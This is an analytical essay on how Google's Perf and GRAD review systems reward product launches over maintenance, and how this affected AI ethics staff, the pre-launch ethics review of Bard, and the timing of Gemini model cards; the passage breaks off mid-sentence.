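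The slogan "landings, not launches" targeted promotion-driven work more directly. In *Launching vs. Landing*, Koepke (2024) says he encountered the idea while working at Google. A launch made a product available, and the landing was the essential work that followed. Koepke says that Google's performance reviews often gave people an incentive to launch, and that launches visibly increased before reviews. He gives no figures, but Google could check this with its launch-approval tool.

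Koepke also says that the idea wasn't an official framework, so it can't have changed the promotion rules by itself. Even if committees had adopted it, it might have helped recent products more than old ones. An engineer can wait a few months to show that a new feature has succeeded, but someone who keeps an eight-year-old system working has no launch or landing to report.

### Conditions that made maintenance visible

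SREs and infrastructure teams had an advantage over the volunteers because maintenance was their job. They didn't have to take time from a launch to do it, and their managers knew who was responsible. A company can set up a similar group to prevent rare harms, such as a disaster that may never happen, but that group's budget may be harder to defend. An SRE team can point to last month's outages, while a group that prevents rare harms may have no recent incidents to cite.

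The work also benefited from assessors who understood it. The people who oversaw Wright's large-scale changes could recognize a worthless clean-up, and might turn down an engineer who wanted to correct a common spelling mistake throughout the codebase but had no way to stop people from making it again. However, they were judging code, not the engineer's career. Only the SREs' separate levels came close to giving maintainers their own standard for promotion. Specialists in rare harms could judge each other's methods in the same way, but they would have fewer failures to check their judgement against.

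Measures agreed in advance are the hardest to transfer to work that prevents rare disasters. If an SRE team cuts a service's outages from 40 a year to 20, anyone can see the improvement within a year. But suppose another team halves the annual chance of a disaster, from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The chance of going ten years without a disaster rises only from about 90 per cent to 95 per cent. Ten years without one would be almost as likely if the team had achieved nothing, and no promotion committee could wait that long anyway.

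An error budget doesn't solve this problem, because it relies on a service being able to fail briefly and recover, which lets its owners decide how much failure to accept. Nobody can sensibly set a quarterly allowance for a disaster that must not happen even once.

Before removing an old system, Google's teams often rehearsed by switching it off for short periods, then longer ones, to find out which other systems still depended on it. The deprecation chapter on Abseil compares this with the company's disaster-recovery exercises. Engineers could record and fix each hidden dependency before it did serious damage, which gave them evidence of prevention without waiting for a real failure. But they already knew which system they were going to remove, and they could switch it back on if something broke. The method is much less useful for harms that nobody has thought of or that nobody can reverse.

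## The 2022 change to the GRAD review system

Maintenance at Google was most likely to be recognized when the people judging it understood the work. In May 2022, Google replaced Perf with Googler Reviews and Development (GRAD), which gave managers the leading role in promotions. This made it more likely that ordinary engineers would be judged by someone who understood their maintenance work, because a manager usually knows which systems are failing and who has been repairing them.

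Krouse and Efrati reported that Google hoped GRAD would improve morale and reduce the time people spent preparing assessments. Sundar Pichai told staff he wanted more of them to feel a sense of accomplishment. Google didn't present GRAD as a way to fix neglected products, and its public outline of the system covered learning, career development, fairness and consistency without mentioning launches or maintenance.

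### The survey behind the change

Pichai said that in surveys only 53 per cent of staff had called the old reviews "time well spent". *Googlers hated their performance review process* (Berger, 2022) repeats the figure correctly, but two other articles misreport it. SightsIn Plus' *Google rolls out new performance review plan* (2022) reports that 53 per cent of employees opposed the old reviews, when a narrow majority had favoured them. Dice's *Google GRAD Review System* (2022) reports that 47 per cent called them a waste of time, but that 47 per cent is everyone outside the 53 per cent and may include people who had no strong opinion.

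Googlegeist, the company's annual staff survey, produced a separate 53 per cent figure in January of the same year, about pay rather than performance reviews. Lodewick (2022), in *'Googlegeist' survey reveals employees aren't happy with pay*, reported that about 53 per cent of employees thought their pay was competitive, down five points from a year earlier.

In the survey Pichai cited, employees who resented the paperwork could have given the same negative answer as employees who thought committees undervalued maintenance. The survey therefore supports the complaint that Perf took too much time, but it isn't evidence that Google's staff shared Lynch's criticism.

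### Perf and GRAD compared

Google's outline leaves out most of the promotion procedure. The fullest description is in *Career Advice About Google* and related guides from Taro, a career-advice site for software engineers. These guides are unofficial, but they match what Google has told its staff about the process.

| | Perf | GRAD |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Twice a year | Once a year |
| Promotion rounds | Twice a year | Twice a year, in March and September |
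| Rating scale, lowest to highest | Needs Improvement, Consistently Meets Expectations, Exceeds Expectations, Strongly Exceeds Expectations, Superb | Not Enough Impact, Moderate Impact, Significant Impact, Outstanding Impact, Transformative Impact |
| Who nominates | The manager, or the candidate in some technical roles | The manager, or the candidate in technical roles with the manager's support |
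| Who decides | Senior staff from outside the team, without the manager | A committee that includes the manager |
| What the committee reads | A packet the candidate assembled | A packet the manager writes, with a "next-level assessment" |
| What colleagues contribute | Written feedback and recommendations in the packet | Feedback to the manager, who summarizes it for the committee |

*AI tool exposed years of suppressed pay, Google executive claims* (Romero, 2026) covers a lawsuit in which a Google executive says she discovered a problem with her pay through an AI tool the company had given her for writing her self-review. Her claim about pay is unproven, but her account suggests that employees still write self-reviews for the annual review now that Perf has ended, and that Google offers software to help with them.

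The standard for promotion also changed, at least on paper. SHRM, an association for personnel managers, relayed a CNBC report on an internal document. Under the new rules, a manager would assess on a form whether an employee had shown the skills for the next level, and Google wouldn't expect the employee to be working at that level already. This could have helped Lynch, whose last committee wanted a longer record of senior-level work.

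It is doubtful how far Google applies the more lenient standard. According to an unsourced profile on the job site Built In, candidates should show at least two quarters of work at the next level, and Taro considers Google more conservative about promotion than comparable companies, especially Meta. The internal document is better evidence of what Google intended in 2022, but an engineer preparing a promotion case today would probably be unwise to rely on it.

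### Whether promotion committees survived

Ryan wrote in May 2022 that management would primarily determine promotions under GRAD. According to Taro, Google kept committees for engineers but changed their membership and what they read. Each committee covers the engineers at one level, such as L3 or L4, and both assigns their ratings and decides who will be promoted. The two decisions are still separate, as they were under Perf.

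Taro calls these meetings calibration, which under Perf was the name for the meetings where managers of similar teams agreed on ratings. Google therefore seems to have moved promotion decisions to a meeting like its old ratings meeting. The engineer's manager takes part and can answer questions, but the other members still have to judge many engineers they don't work with. They also see less of the feedback from colleagues than the old committees did, because they read only the manager's summary of it.

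Taro's description covers engineers in general and mentions no exception for senior levels. Google's outline doesn't mention committees for anyone, so it's unclear whether sales staff or senior executives go through similar ones.

### The rating targets of late 2022

Google announced GRAD in May 2022, saying that most employees were doing great work. By November, according to Jon Victor of The Information, Google had asked managers to rate 6 per cent of employees, about 10,000 people, as low performers, compared with 2 per cent under Perf. Managers could use these ratings to deny people bonuses and stock.

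Google projected that 22 per cent of employees would receive one of the two highest ratings, down from 27 per cent, according to Recruiting News Network's *Google tells employees more of them will be at risk* (2022), a copy of a December CNBC report. The highest rating, Transformative Impact, was for employees who had "achieved the near-impossible". An engineer who prevented a failure would find such an achievement especially hard to show.

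The 2 and 6 per cent figures aren't exactly comparable. Entrepreneur's *Google Could Put Over 10,000 On Notice With Its New Rating System* explains that the low group now consisted of the bottom two ratings, whereas Perf had counted only the bottom one. Moderate Impact, the second lowest, meant that an employee had not consistently met the standards of their job. Some employees who would have received Consistently Meets Expectations under Perf may therefore have moved into the low group without doing worse work.

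Under Perf, 71 per cent of employees received neither a low rating nor one of the top two. Google projected that 72 per cent would fall in the equivalent group under GRAD, all rated Significant Impact. Perf had split this group between two ratings, so an engineer who did somewhat more than the job required, perhaps by documenting an old system, could earn Exceeds Expectations. Under GRAD, the same engineer would need Outstanding Impact to stand out from the majority.

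Before giving either low rating, managers had to warn the employee in a meeting called a "support check-in". Entrepreneur reported that managers had to hold a minimum number of these meetings. At an all-hands meeting on 8 December, employees complained that managers, especially in Google Cloud, had received quotas for check-ins days before the deadline, and that two weeks was too little time to improve. Fiona Cicconi, Google's chief people officer, conceded that late check-ins weren't ideal. Executives denied having quotas for low ratings.

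Williams (2022) reported in *Google is toughening its performance reviews to identify 10,000 low performers* that many employees suspected Google was preparing layoffs. Google cut jobs soon afterwards, in January 2023. The timing explains their fear, but it doesn't prove that Google designed GRAD for layoffs. Google had announced the system eight months before the cuts, when it expected most employees to earn more under GRAD than under Perf.

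The change matters for maintenance because it made a year without impressive results riskier for engineers. Lynch's early work on the pipeline kept him from being promoted but earned him an excellent rating. Under GRAD, an engineer whose manager doesn't value such work risks a Moderate Impact rating. Taro says that rating carries a high risk of a performance improvement plan, a formal set of targets that usually lasts three to six months.

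### Fewer promotions to senior levels in 2023

In March 2023, Google told employees in an email to expect fewer promotions to L6 and above than when the company was growing quickly, according to a CNBC report carried by NECN. Google described the process as "manager-led", with managers nominating people they thought were ready. Employees in technical roles could also nominate themselves, but only from 6 to 8 March. Google sent the email on a Monday, apparently the day this window opened.

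Such a short window favours people who already know they want to apply. Google had reason to worry about this, because Bock credited a single reminder with a large increase in applications from women around 2010. But self-nomination had also become less valuable because, according to Taro, a candidate can't succeed without a manager willing to write the packet.

Google said the limit was meant to keep the number of senior staff growing in proportion to the company. This makes an engineer's chance of promotion depend on hiring. Suppose a company has 10,000 people at L6 and above and none of them leave. If its workforce grows by 20 per cent in a year, it can add 2,000 senior people and keep the same proportion. If it grows by 2 per cent, it can add only 200, however good the candidates are.

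Revenue at Alphabet, Google's parent company, grew 1 per cent in the last quarter of 2022, compared with 32 per cent a year earlier, according to Fortune (2023). Its workforce had grown about twice as fast as its sales over the year. Investors, including the hedge fund TCI, were demanding cuts. TCI's founder, Christopher Hohn, had written to Alphabet that it had too many employees and paid them too much.

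The limit makes comparisons between candidates more important. If ten engineers apply for L6 and a committee ranks one with an excellent maintenance record fourth, she is promoted when there are five places but not when there are three. The committee may value maintenance just as much in both cases. An engineer who expects only three places has more reason to look for a project that will put her at the top of the list.

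### Larger rewards for high ratings in 2025

In April 2025, John Casey, Google's vice-president for compensation and benefits, sent employees an email titled "Strengthening our Performance Culture". He wrote that more people would be able to receive the Outstanding Impact rating and that managers would have more money to reward some of those rated Significant Impact. HRKatha (2025) reported that the change would affect pay from the 2026 cycle.

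Google didn't increase the total budget. Each rating carries a multiplier that determines an employee's bonus and stock award, as TechRepublic's *Google to Cut Bonuses for Underperforming Staff Under New Rewards Framework* explains. Casey wrote that the company would slightly reduce the multipliers for Significant and Moderate Impact to pay for the change, according to Asianet Newsable. People rated Significant Impact would still get more than their target bonus. If their multiplier fell from 1.10 to 1.05, for example, someone with a target of $30,000 would lose $1,500 and still receive $1,500 above target. (These amounts are invented.)

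The email partly reversed the 2022 decision to make high ratings rarer. It also increased the reward for moving from the middle rating to the next one. By Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning, whether this hurt maintenance depends on what managers count as outstanding. Managers can now offer more money for work they rate as outstanding, whether that includes difficult repairs or only launches.

### The dispute over quotas

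Google has repeatedly denied that it forces ratings to fit a set distribution. Newsio (2025) reported this as the company's position in January 2025, when employees were petitioning against layoffs. The petition, the Alphabet Workers Union's *Googlers for Job Security* (2025), contends that GRAD "encourages a particular distribution of ratings" and ignores individual merit. In its 2026 update, the union makes the stronger claim that managers can give each rating to only a set percentage of workers.

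Casey's email, quoted in HR Grapevine's *Google boosts comp for top performers* (2025), refers to "the ratings distribution guidance we give to leaders", so there is at least a recommended distribution. Google can give such guidance and still allow exceptions, so its denial may be accurate. But The Information's report that Google asked managers for 6 per cent, together with the complaints about check-in quotas, suggests that some managers felt obliged to follow the numbers in 2022.

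A distribution of this kind cannot apply to every team, since six per cent of an eight-person team is about half a person. Six per cent of 50 people is three, and their managers have to agree on which three. An engineer's rating may then depend partly on how well their manager argues, and managers have to defend less visible maintenance work to other managers who are also protecting their own staff.

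By July 2026, more than 4,500 employees had signed the petition, according to TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* (2026). That is a little over 2 per cent of a workforce of over 190,000, although the union aimed the petition at offices in the United States and Canada, and most of its demands concern layoffs. At a rally that month, Meghan Day, a senior software engineer, described GRAD as a bell-curve system. KQED's *4,500 Google Employees Demand Job Security Amid Big Tech Layoffs* (2026) reported that the employees wanted to abolish GRAD, but the union, in its own text, asks only for an end to quotas.

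According to Quartz (2026), Parul Koul, a software engineer and the union's president, spoke of an environment "driven by fear" in which employees might be set against their colleagues. If she is right, helping teammates with urgent launches, as Lynch did, would be a greater sacrifice now, because helping a colleague earn a scarce rating could reduce the helper's own chance of getting one. A manager who knew about the help could give credit for it, but would then have to persuade the committee.

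### AI use as a criterion in 2026

In 2025, Google began to expect employees to use AI in their daily work. That June, Megan Kacholia, a vice-president of engineering, added AI use to software engineers' job descriptions. Pichai told staff in July that they had to use AI for the company to move forward, and some employees predicted that their reviews would take AI use into account, according to Entrepreneur's *Google Reportedly Told Its Staff to Use AI More*.

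In early 2026, Google began counting AI use in some software engineers' reviews for the first time, according to *Tech firms aren't just encouraging workers to use AI. They're enforcing It*, a Wall Street Journal article published in Hindustan Times. A spokeswoman said managers could consider AI use but didn't have to. People Matters' *Google increases pressure on employees to adopt AI* reports that the expectation to use AI then spread to sales, strategy and other non-technical teams, where some employees heard that it would affect their reviews that year. Google expects more senior staff to be more skilled with AI, according to Infobae's *Google hizo lo que ninguna empresa se animaba a decir* (2026).

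OKdiario's *En Google, ya no basta con "probar" la IA* reports that some Google sales teams had weekly quotas for using internal AI tools. Such a quota measures how often people use a tool rather than what they achieve with it, so it can distract them from launches or maintenance. At Meta, some employees prompted AI systems more often just to increase their recorded use, and one built a leaderboard with titles such as "Token Legend". Digital Trends' *Meta is changing how it judges employees after an unusual AI experiment* reports that Meta has since told engineers it won't use such counts to measure their impact.

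Google's rule for engineers leaves more to the manager's judgement. Engineers can use AI to write missing tests or update old code as well as to build new features, so the rule doesn't itself favour launches. But faster coding creates more code to maintain. Anat Ashkenazi, Google's finance chief, said when presenting the late-2025 results that AI agents were generating about half of the company's code, which engineers then reviewed. If a manager gives credit for the amount of code an engineer produces with AI, someone who uses it to delete old code may look less productive.

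### What GRAD does to the reward for launches

GRAD's greatest advantage for maintenance is that someone who knows the work now writes the promotion case. Under GRAD, Lynch's manager could have explained the pipeline's misleading failure counts to the committee, which would probably have made Lynch's first refusal less likely.

Engineers may also waste less effort on impressing committee members who don't know their work. In its essay on the old system, Warp complains that engineers wrote design documents after finishing a feature, solely to explain it to a promotion committee, and gave talks mainly to demonstrate a contribution to the community. A manager who followed the project has less need for either, though other committee members may still ask for evidence.

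GRAD also lets engineers and managers agree on expectations in advance. For example, an engineer could arrange at the start of the year to spend a quarter of their time maintaining an old system and have this count towards their rating. The manager who directs the maintenance now has more control over the reward for it.

The arrangement works only if the manager wants the maintenance done. Warp's former Google manager says that managers, too, created new products while existing ones languished, because a launch was one of the best ways to get promoted. GRAD didn't remove that motive. A manager who needs a launch to get promoted has a reason to assign engineers to it and praise them for it afterwards.

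The invented example from the discussion of Lynch's case, in which the committee gave maintenance a tenth of the credit it gave launches, shows how much this could matter. Suppose that one manager gives both kinds of work 2 percentage points an hour, while another gives 2 points for launches and nothing for maintenance:

| Who judges the work | Chance with 40 hours on launches | Chance with 30 on launches and 10 on maintenance |
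|---|---|---|
| Committee of strangers | 80% | 62% |
| Manager who values both equally | 80% | 80% |
| Manager who values only launches | 80% | 60% |

A manager who cares only about launches is hardly worse than the imagined committee of strangers. If half of all managers were like that and the other half valued maintenance, half of the engineers could do the 10 hours of maintenance that the firm needs without harming their chances of promotion, and the firm would be better off than under Perf. But Google's real committees may have been fairer to maintenance than the imagined one. If they gave it 1 point an hour, an engineer who did 10 hours would have had a 70 per cent chance of promotion under Perf, and a manager who cares only about launches would reduce that to 60 per cent.

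Bock's objections to powerful managers apply again. If employees hide their failures from their manager, maintenance suffers especially, because it depends on engineers admitting that something they built is fragile. The committee provides some protection against an unfair manager, but it sees colleagues' feedback only in that manager's summary.

An engineer who changes managers can lose the person who knows their work best. When Google dissolved Lynch's team, he could still submit the record he had kept. Under GRAD, a new manager might have had to write his case after knowing him for a few weeks. The company's later cuts make this more likely. TechSpot reports that Google eliminated more than a third of the managers of small teams in the summer of 2025. If three managers with four engineers each become two with six each, both remaining managers have to keep track of 50 per cent more people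 and may not notice what each engineer has been fixing.

Other causes of launch-seeking remained after the reform. Promotions are still scarce, and have been scarcer at L6 and above since 2023. Every rating on the new scale contains the word "impact", and maintainers still have to show the impact of preventing failures. GRAD also doesn't address the complaint that Google preferred difficult problems to useful ones.

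### Evidence of a change in maintenance

No published data show whether GRAD has led Google's engineers to maintain their systems better or worse. The fall in product closures began before 2022, and closures are a poor measure of maintenance. The improvement that Google's researchers found in their technical-debt surveys also mostly occurred under Perf.

Those surveys would be a natural source of evidence, since Google began them four years before GRAD, but the job cuts make them harder to interpret, as they do the closure rates. If engineers reported more trouble with old code in 2023, the cause might have been the new incentives or the loss of colleagues who understood that code. It would be more useful to compare teams whose managers gave high ratings for maintenance with similar teams whose managers didn't, but only Google has the records to do this.

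Since 2022, employees have publicly commented mostly on low ratings, quotas and layoffs. They rarely mention launches, perhaps because GRAD solved part of the old problem, or because people who fear for their jobs worry less about promotion. But the union did complain in its 2026 update that Google has lost institutional knowledge through layoffs. Google has also offered voluntary exit packages to more than 70,000 employees, by the union's count, and anyone who accepts one may leave behind a system that nobody else knows how to repair.

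## AI ethics and fairness staff at Google, 2018–2023

GRAD made an engineer's promotion depend more on whether their manager values the work. Staff who worked on AI ethics and fairness had already found that many people at Google weren't sure such work was part of the job. Fairness work involves looking for ways an AI system serves some groups worse than others, and trying to correct them, such as when face-analysis software is almost always right about white men but often wrong about Black women. Fairness work counts as safety work because it aims to reduce harm from AI systems, and it came under Google's performance review system years before the company had a chatbot to test.

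### The Ethical AI team

Margaret Mitchell joined Google in 2016 and began working on fairness in machine learning. The Ethical AI team began in 2017, when two colleagues asked her to become their manager, according to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*. Timnit Gebru became the team's co-lead in September 2018. The team grew to about a dozen people. Their main job was research, but Mitchell also wanted them to influence Google's products.

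In late 2018, Mitchell told Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, that vague complaints to the personnel department about her personality had kept her from being promoted. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports that she blamed performance reviews that unfairly called her uncollaborative. Dean disputed that her treatment had anything to do with her being a woman, but later let her change supervisors. Mitchell also says that someone in the personnel department called her unlikable, aggressive and self-promotional. Google says it found no evidence that anyone there used those words.

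The complaints came while Mitchell was going from team to team to promote her fairness project, so the work may have caused some of the friction. Promotion packets included colleagues' feedback, so someone whose job was to find faults in other teams' products might need praise from the people they had criticized. But Mitchell's account doesn't show whether colleagues objected to her work, her manner or her sex, and the promotion committees' reasons aren't public.

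Google promoted Gebru at least once. Bloomberg reports that Dean helped her win promotion during a performance review in spring 2020. Simonite describes a promotion after the talks of late 2018, when Dean told her that the hiring committee hadn't seen her whole résumé, an explanation she doubted. These may be separate promotions or different accounts of the same one. Either way, working on AI ethics didn't rule out promotion at Google. But Gebru was a well-known researcher, and Google judged research scientists partly on their publications. An engineer who quietly corrected a biased feature would have had less evidence to support a promotion.

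Members of the team noticed that Smart Reply, the Gmail feature that offers short answers to emails, suggested replies that treated an engineer as a man. One of them quietly raised this with an engineer on the product, and after more conversations Google removed gendered pronouns from the suggestions. In January 2019, Mitchell, Gebru and seven collaborators introduced Model Cards, short documents that record when an algorithm is likely to be accurate and when it is likely to fail. Simonite says Mitchell deliberately made ethics work resemble a product because Google's engineers prized launches. She gave Model Cards a neutral name and offered them to other teams, and Google's cloud division adopted them. Google later published model cards for its Gemini models.

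Model Cards were easy to describe in a promotion packet because they had a name, a date, a research paper and a list of users. The Smart Reply repair improved someone else's product, and its success meant that users no longer saw a problem. Mitchell and Gebru say that colleagues sometimes denied them credit when their work had an effect. Mitchell wrote code for product teams herself because Google didn't regularly assign engineers to this sort of work.

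The team had some influence but little authority. It helped persuade Google to give up possible revenue by limiting a face-recognition service to identifying public figures for media customers. But when Mitchell wanted colleagues to use a more accurate term for face-analysis software, she had to bring in people two levels above her before anyone took the request seriously.

The team couldn't always decide what it published. In November 2020, Megan Kacholia, a vice-president in Google Research, ordered Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google authors' names from it. Dean said the paper fell below Google's standard and ignored relevant research. Google judged its researchers partly on publications, so the order also threatened work that could have counted in their favour. Gebru set conditions for staying. Google said it had accepted her resignation,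 but she says it fired her. Fortune (2020) reported that her colleagues then asked Google to remove Kacholia from their chain of command. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, accusing her of copying confidential documents out of the company.

That month, Google put ten teams, including Ethical AI, under Marian Croak, a vice-president who had managed site reliability. It also added diversity goals to the performance evaluations of staff at vice-president level and above, according to VentureBeat. Google was therefore willing to use reviews to encourage something other than launches, though these goals concerned its workforce, not the fairness of its products. In May 2021, Croak promised to double the number of AI ethics researchers. Alex Hanna, a former member of the Ethical AI team, told Tech Brew in 2022 that this "definitely hasn't happened". Croak replied that Google was still expanding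 its responsible-AI teams.

### Ethics review before the Bard launch

Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) drew on accounts from 18 current and former workers and internal documents. The workers said that Google had told its safety and ethics staff not to get in the way of its new AI tools or try to stop them. They described the ethics group as disempowered and demoralized. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams that applied its AI principles.

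Google's leaders declared a "code red" in December 2022, and managers told Bard's staff to work at "Bard speed". At that pace, Victor writes in *Google’s ‘Wartime’ Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture*, a legal review could start and finish in one day, and a feature that might once have taken a quarter took a week. Sissie Hsiao, the executive in charge of Bard, later described the aim as "quality over speed, but fast", according to Quartz.

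Google scored products' readiness for release in several categories. In December, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the ethics reviewers that child safety still had to reach 100 per cent, but that 80 or 85 per cent might be enough for fairness. Employees who tested Bard before the launch reported that its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash. In February, one of them asked Google not to launch Bard, in an internal message that nearly 7,000 people viewed.

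Members of Gennai's team then submitted a risk evaluation concluding that Bard wasn't ready. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled it. Gennai said the decision wasn't hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with more safeguards and suitable disclaimers. Some employees thought that Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. In both accounts, the reviewers had no power to stop a launch.

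Google's *The AI Principles Review Process* describes reviewers who decide whether Google should pursue an application. Any team can ask them for advice, and they also consider a stream of new papers and product ideas. But two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, with exceptions for research papers, Google Cloud's own process, and research in sensitive areas such as biometrics or children. If the employees were right, a team could often avoid delaying its launch by not asking for a review.

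The report's one direct claim about performance reviews comes from a former employee, who said they had asked to work on fairness in machine learning and that managers had discouraged this so persistently that it affected their review. The managers complained that fairness was getting in the way of the employee's "real work".

This is one anonymous person's account, and it doesn't give the rating or the managers' side. It also has no exact date, so the review could have been under Perf or GRAD. If fairness work left less time for the employee's main job, the managers may have marked the employee down for unfinished work there, without meaning to punish the fairness work. Even so, the account shows that having a manager who knows about the work is not enough, because these managers knew about it and considered it a distraction.

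### Two interview studies

Two studies asked people at several companies about similar problems. Their participants worked in different parts of the industry, so the studies can show a common pattern but can't measure how often these problems occurred at Google.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people from 19 organizations in late 2019. Most were in the United States, and they included engineers, lawyers, product managers and personnel staff whose work affected AI products, but not people who only did research. The researchers recruited participants through other participants' recommendations and asked specifically what each person's employer evaluated and rewarded.

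Ali, Christin and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and conducted 25 interviews for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). They also spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars. Most interview participants were current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and four worked in machine learning without focusing on ethics. One of the four researchers worked at Google Research, but the paper uses invented names and does not identify the participants' companies.

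Neither sample was random. Many of the people Ali and colleagues approached declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, and people who had bad experiences may have been more willing to talk, or more afraid to. The studies are better evidence of how these problems arise than of how common they are.

### Work that earns no credit

Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people, 11 of whom did their responsible-AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs. Even if the sample had been random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to three fifths, so the often-quoted figure of 40 per cent is imprecise. One participant said that many volunteers struggled to fit the work into their performance evaluations. In several cases, an employer created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model that was being prepared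 for release.

Most participants had some difficulty explaining what their work achieved. Product teams measured clicks, new users and customer retention, while the benefits of fairness work might appear much later, or never in those figures. Some participants argued that fixing a problem before launch was cheaper than fixing it afterwards. Lynch also had difficulty explaining what his work on a data pipeline achieved, but his team at least agreed that maintaining it was his job.

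Ali and colleagues describe an intern at a company that made its money from keeping users engaged. His job was to find proof that leaving a harmful feature alone would cost the company more money than restricting it. He never saw anyone find such proof, and without it the company continued to favour engagement.

An employer can partly solve this by making the work official and deciding in advance what counts as success. One ethics worker in the study had heard that persuading the chief executive to adopt a fairness goal as one of the company's main metrics would change everything. But several participants thought fairness was inherently hard to measure. Engineers asked what score they had to reach, 80 or 85 per cent, and there was often no clear answer. Google had scores of this kind before Bard's launch, and Gennai's advice to the reviewers shows that a company in a hurry can lower them.

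### Work that slows a launch

Some ethics work can hurt a career even when it is noticed. Nyalleng Moorosi, a former Google researcher, told Bloomberg that the company had hired people like her to say when something wasn't ready for the public, "and so you are slowing down the process". A former ethics worker in the study by Ali and colleagues said that no vice-president wanted to defend the team when it got in the way of somebody's launch. Another participant left his company because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel a product, with no protection if they resented it.

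The invented example from the discussion of Lynch's case can show why this needs a different remedy. Suppose the engineer who had an 80 per cent chance of promotion from 40 weekly hours of launches moves 10 of those hours to fairness work. In the lower row of this table, each fairness hour also annoys the people whose launch it delays, which costs the engineer 1 point:

| | Fairness work earns no credit | Fairness work earns the same credit as launches |
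|---|---|---|
| No penalty for delays | 60% | 80% |
| Penalty for delays | 50% | 70% |

Giving engineers full credit for fairness work is enough if lack of credit is the only problem. But an engineer who is also penalized would still end up 10 points behind a colleague who works only on launches. A company that wants the fairness work done would also have to remove the penalty, for example by having someone outside the delayed team evaluate the engineer.

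If a review delays a launch by two weeks and the team misses the deadline for one of the year's two promotion rounds, engineers who needed that launch for their promotion case may have to wait another six months. Some of them may later give feedback on the reviewer. Under GRAD, the reviewer's own manager may also be responsible for the delayed product, for example if the reviewer is an engineer who does fairness work alongside a main job.

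Ali and colleagues argue that product staff risk their promotions if they stop to examine ethical concerns. They infer this from the way companies evaluate people by launch deadlines and metrics, and they don't report anyone losing a promotion for this reason. Their interviews give stronger evidence for a different point, that ethics workers felt exposed. They also found that most product teams were receptive to ethics work in principle but usually said there was no time for it before the launch.

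Earlier reviews reduce this conflict. Participants reported good experiences when teams consulted them while a product was still an idea, because their suggestions could easily change its direction. But teams often came to them only after training a model, when any serious objection threatened the schedule.

Mandatory reviews would also make it harder to blame an individual for a delay. A few participants worked at companies where every project began with an impact assessment and a committee had to approve sensitive uses. Others wanted ethics to have the same formal standing as privacy and security, with Google's existing launch approvals as a model. At a workshop run by Rakova and colleagues, several groups recommended letting people at different levels veto an AI system, with no one able to overrule them.

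Reviewers with this kind of veto can be wrong, and rewarding them for every launch they delayed would give them a reason to raise weak objections. Someone who understands the risk and has no stake in the launch would still have to judge whether each objection was sound.

### Work lost in reorganizations

Reorganizations can undo ethics work that colleagues valued and rewarded. Ali and colleagues interviewed an intern who had three bosses in three months. He couldn't find out what earlier staff had tried, so he risked repeating it. Other participants had no authority to demand changes, so they depended on personal relationships, which an ethics worker has to rebuild when a company moves the people involved. One participant made a point of finding out who had influence on each product team before presenting his results.

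These relationships also seem to have been few. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but it suggests how much could depend on a few contacts. In the earlier study, 14 of the 26 participants worked alone on responsible AI, so the effort could end if they left or transferred.

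The Ethical AI team lost both its leaders within three months and moved under Marian Croak. Two months later, Alex Hanna told Bloomberg that the team still seemed to be in "a holding pattern". Google's job cuts in January 2023 removed at least three people from the responsible-AI team, including its head of governance and programs. In 2024, Google moved responsible-AI teams again, into Google DeepMind.

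Lynch lost several projects this way, but he could still take his record of finished work to a committee. An ethics worker whose main achievement is getting product teams to ask for advice early has little to put in such a record, and a new manager may not know about that achievement. Written decisions and test results would help a successor, but they can't replace the trust that led teams to ask. Reorganizations can also be useful. Croak's appointment brought scattered teams together, and in the study by Rakova and colleagues, many people with official roles had benefited from being able to reshape their jobs.

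### Research since 2025

The description of this work as done by unpaid volunteers is now partly out of date. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies from 2019 to August 2025. It concludes that people in the industry have become more aware of responsible AI and that the work has become more professional and routine, but that they often still lack the expertise, training and organizational support to do it well. The two interview studies fall within the same period, so the review may draw partly on their evidence.

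*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) combined interviews with a survey of product managers who worked with generative AI. It tested whether leadership commitment, written principles, policies and incentives at a company were associated with more responsible practices. With leadership commitment, the odds of each practice were 1.94 to 4.42 times as high. If half of the product managers without any of these conditions followed a practice, 66 to 82 per cent of those with committed leaders would follow it. With principles, the odds ranged from 1.83 times as high for protecting data privacy to 7.06 times as high for responsible-AI training.

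Leadership commitment, principles and policies were each associated with every practice in the survey. The study doesn't report the same for incentives, although its interviews suggest product managers can take only certain steps without them. This fits the Bard case, where reviewers could apply written principles but senior leaders wanted a launch. The survey can't establish causation, because companies with committed leaders may also have had more money, stricter legal duties or customers who asked harder questions.

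## Gemini releases and the timing of their safety reports

Gemini models and their model cards are dated, so outsiders can check whether Google's safety documentation keeps up with its launches. In spring 2025, the documentation fell weeks behind. Since August 2025, Google has generally had a card ready by the day a model reached the public.

### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025. It claimed that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but it published no model card. On 3 April, TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) reported Google's explanation that the release was "experimental" and the card would follow when the model became generally available. This explanation didn't cover the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had been generally available since February and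 also had no published card.

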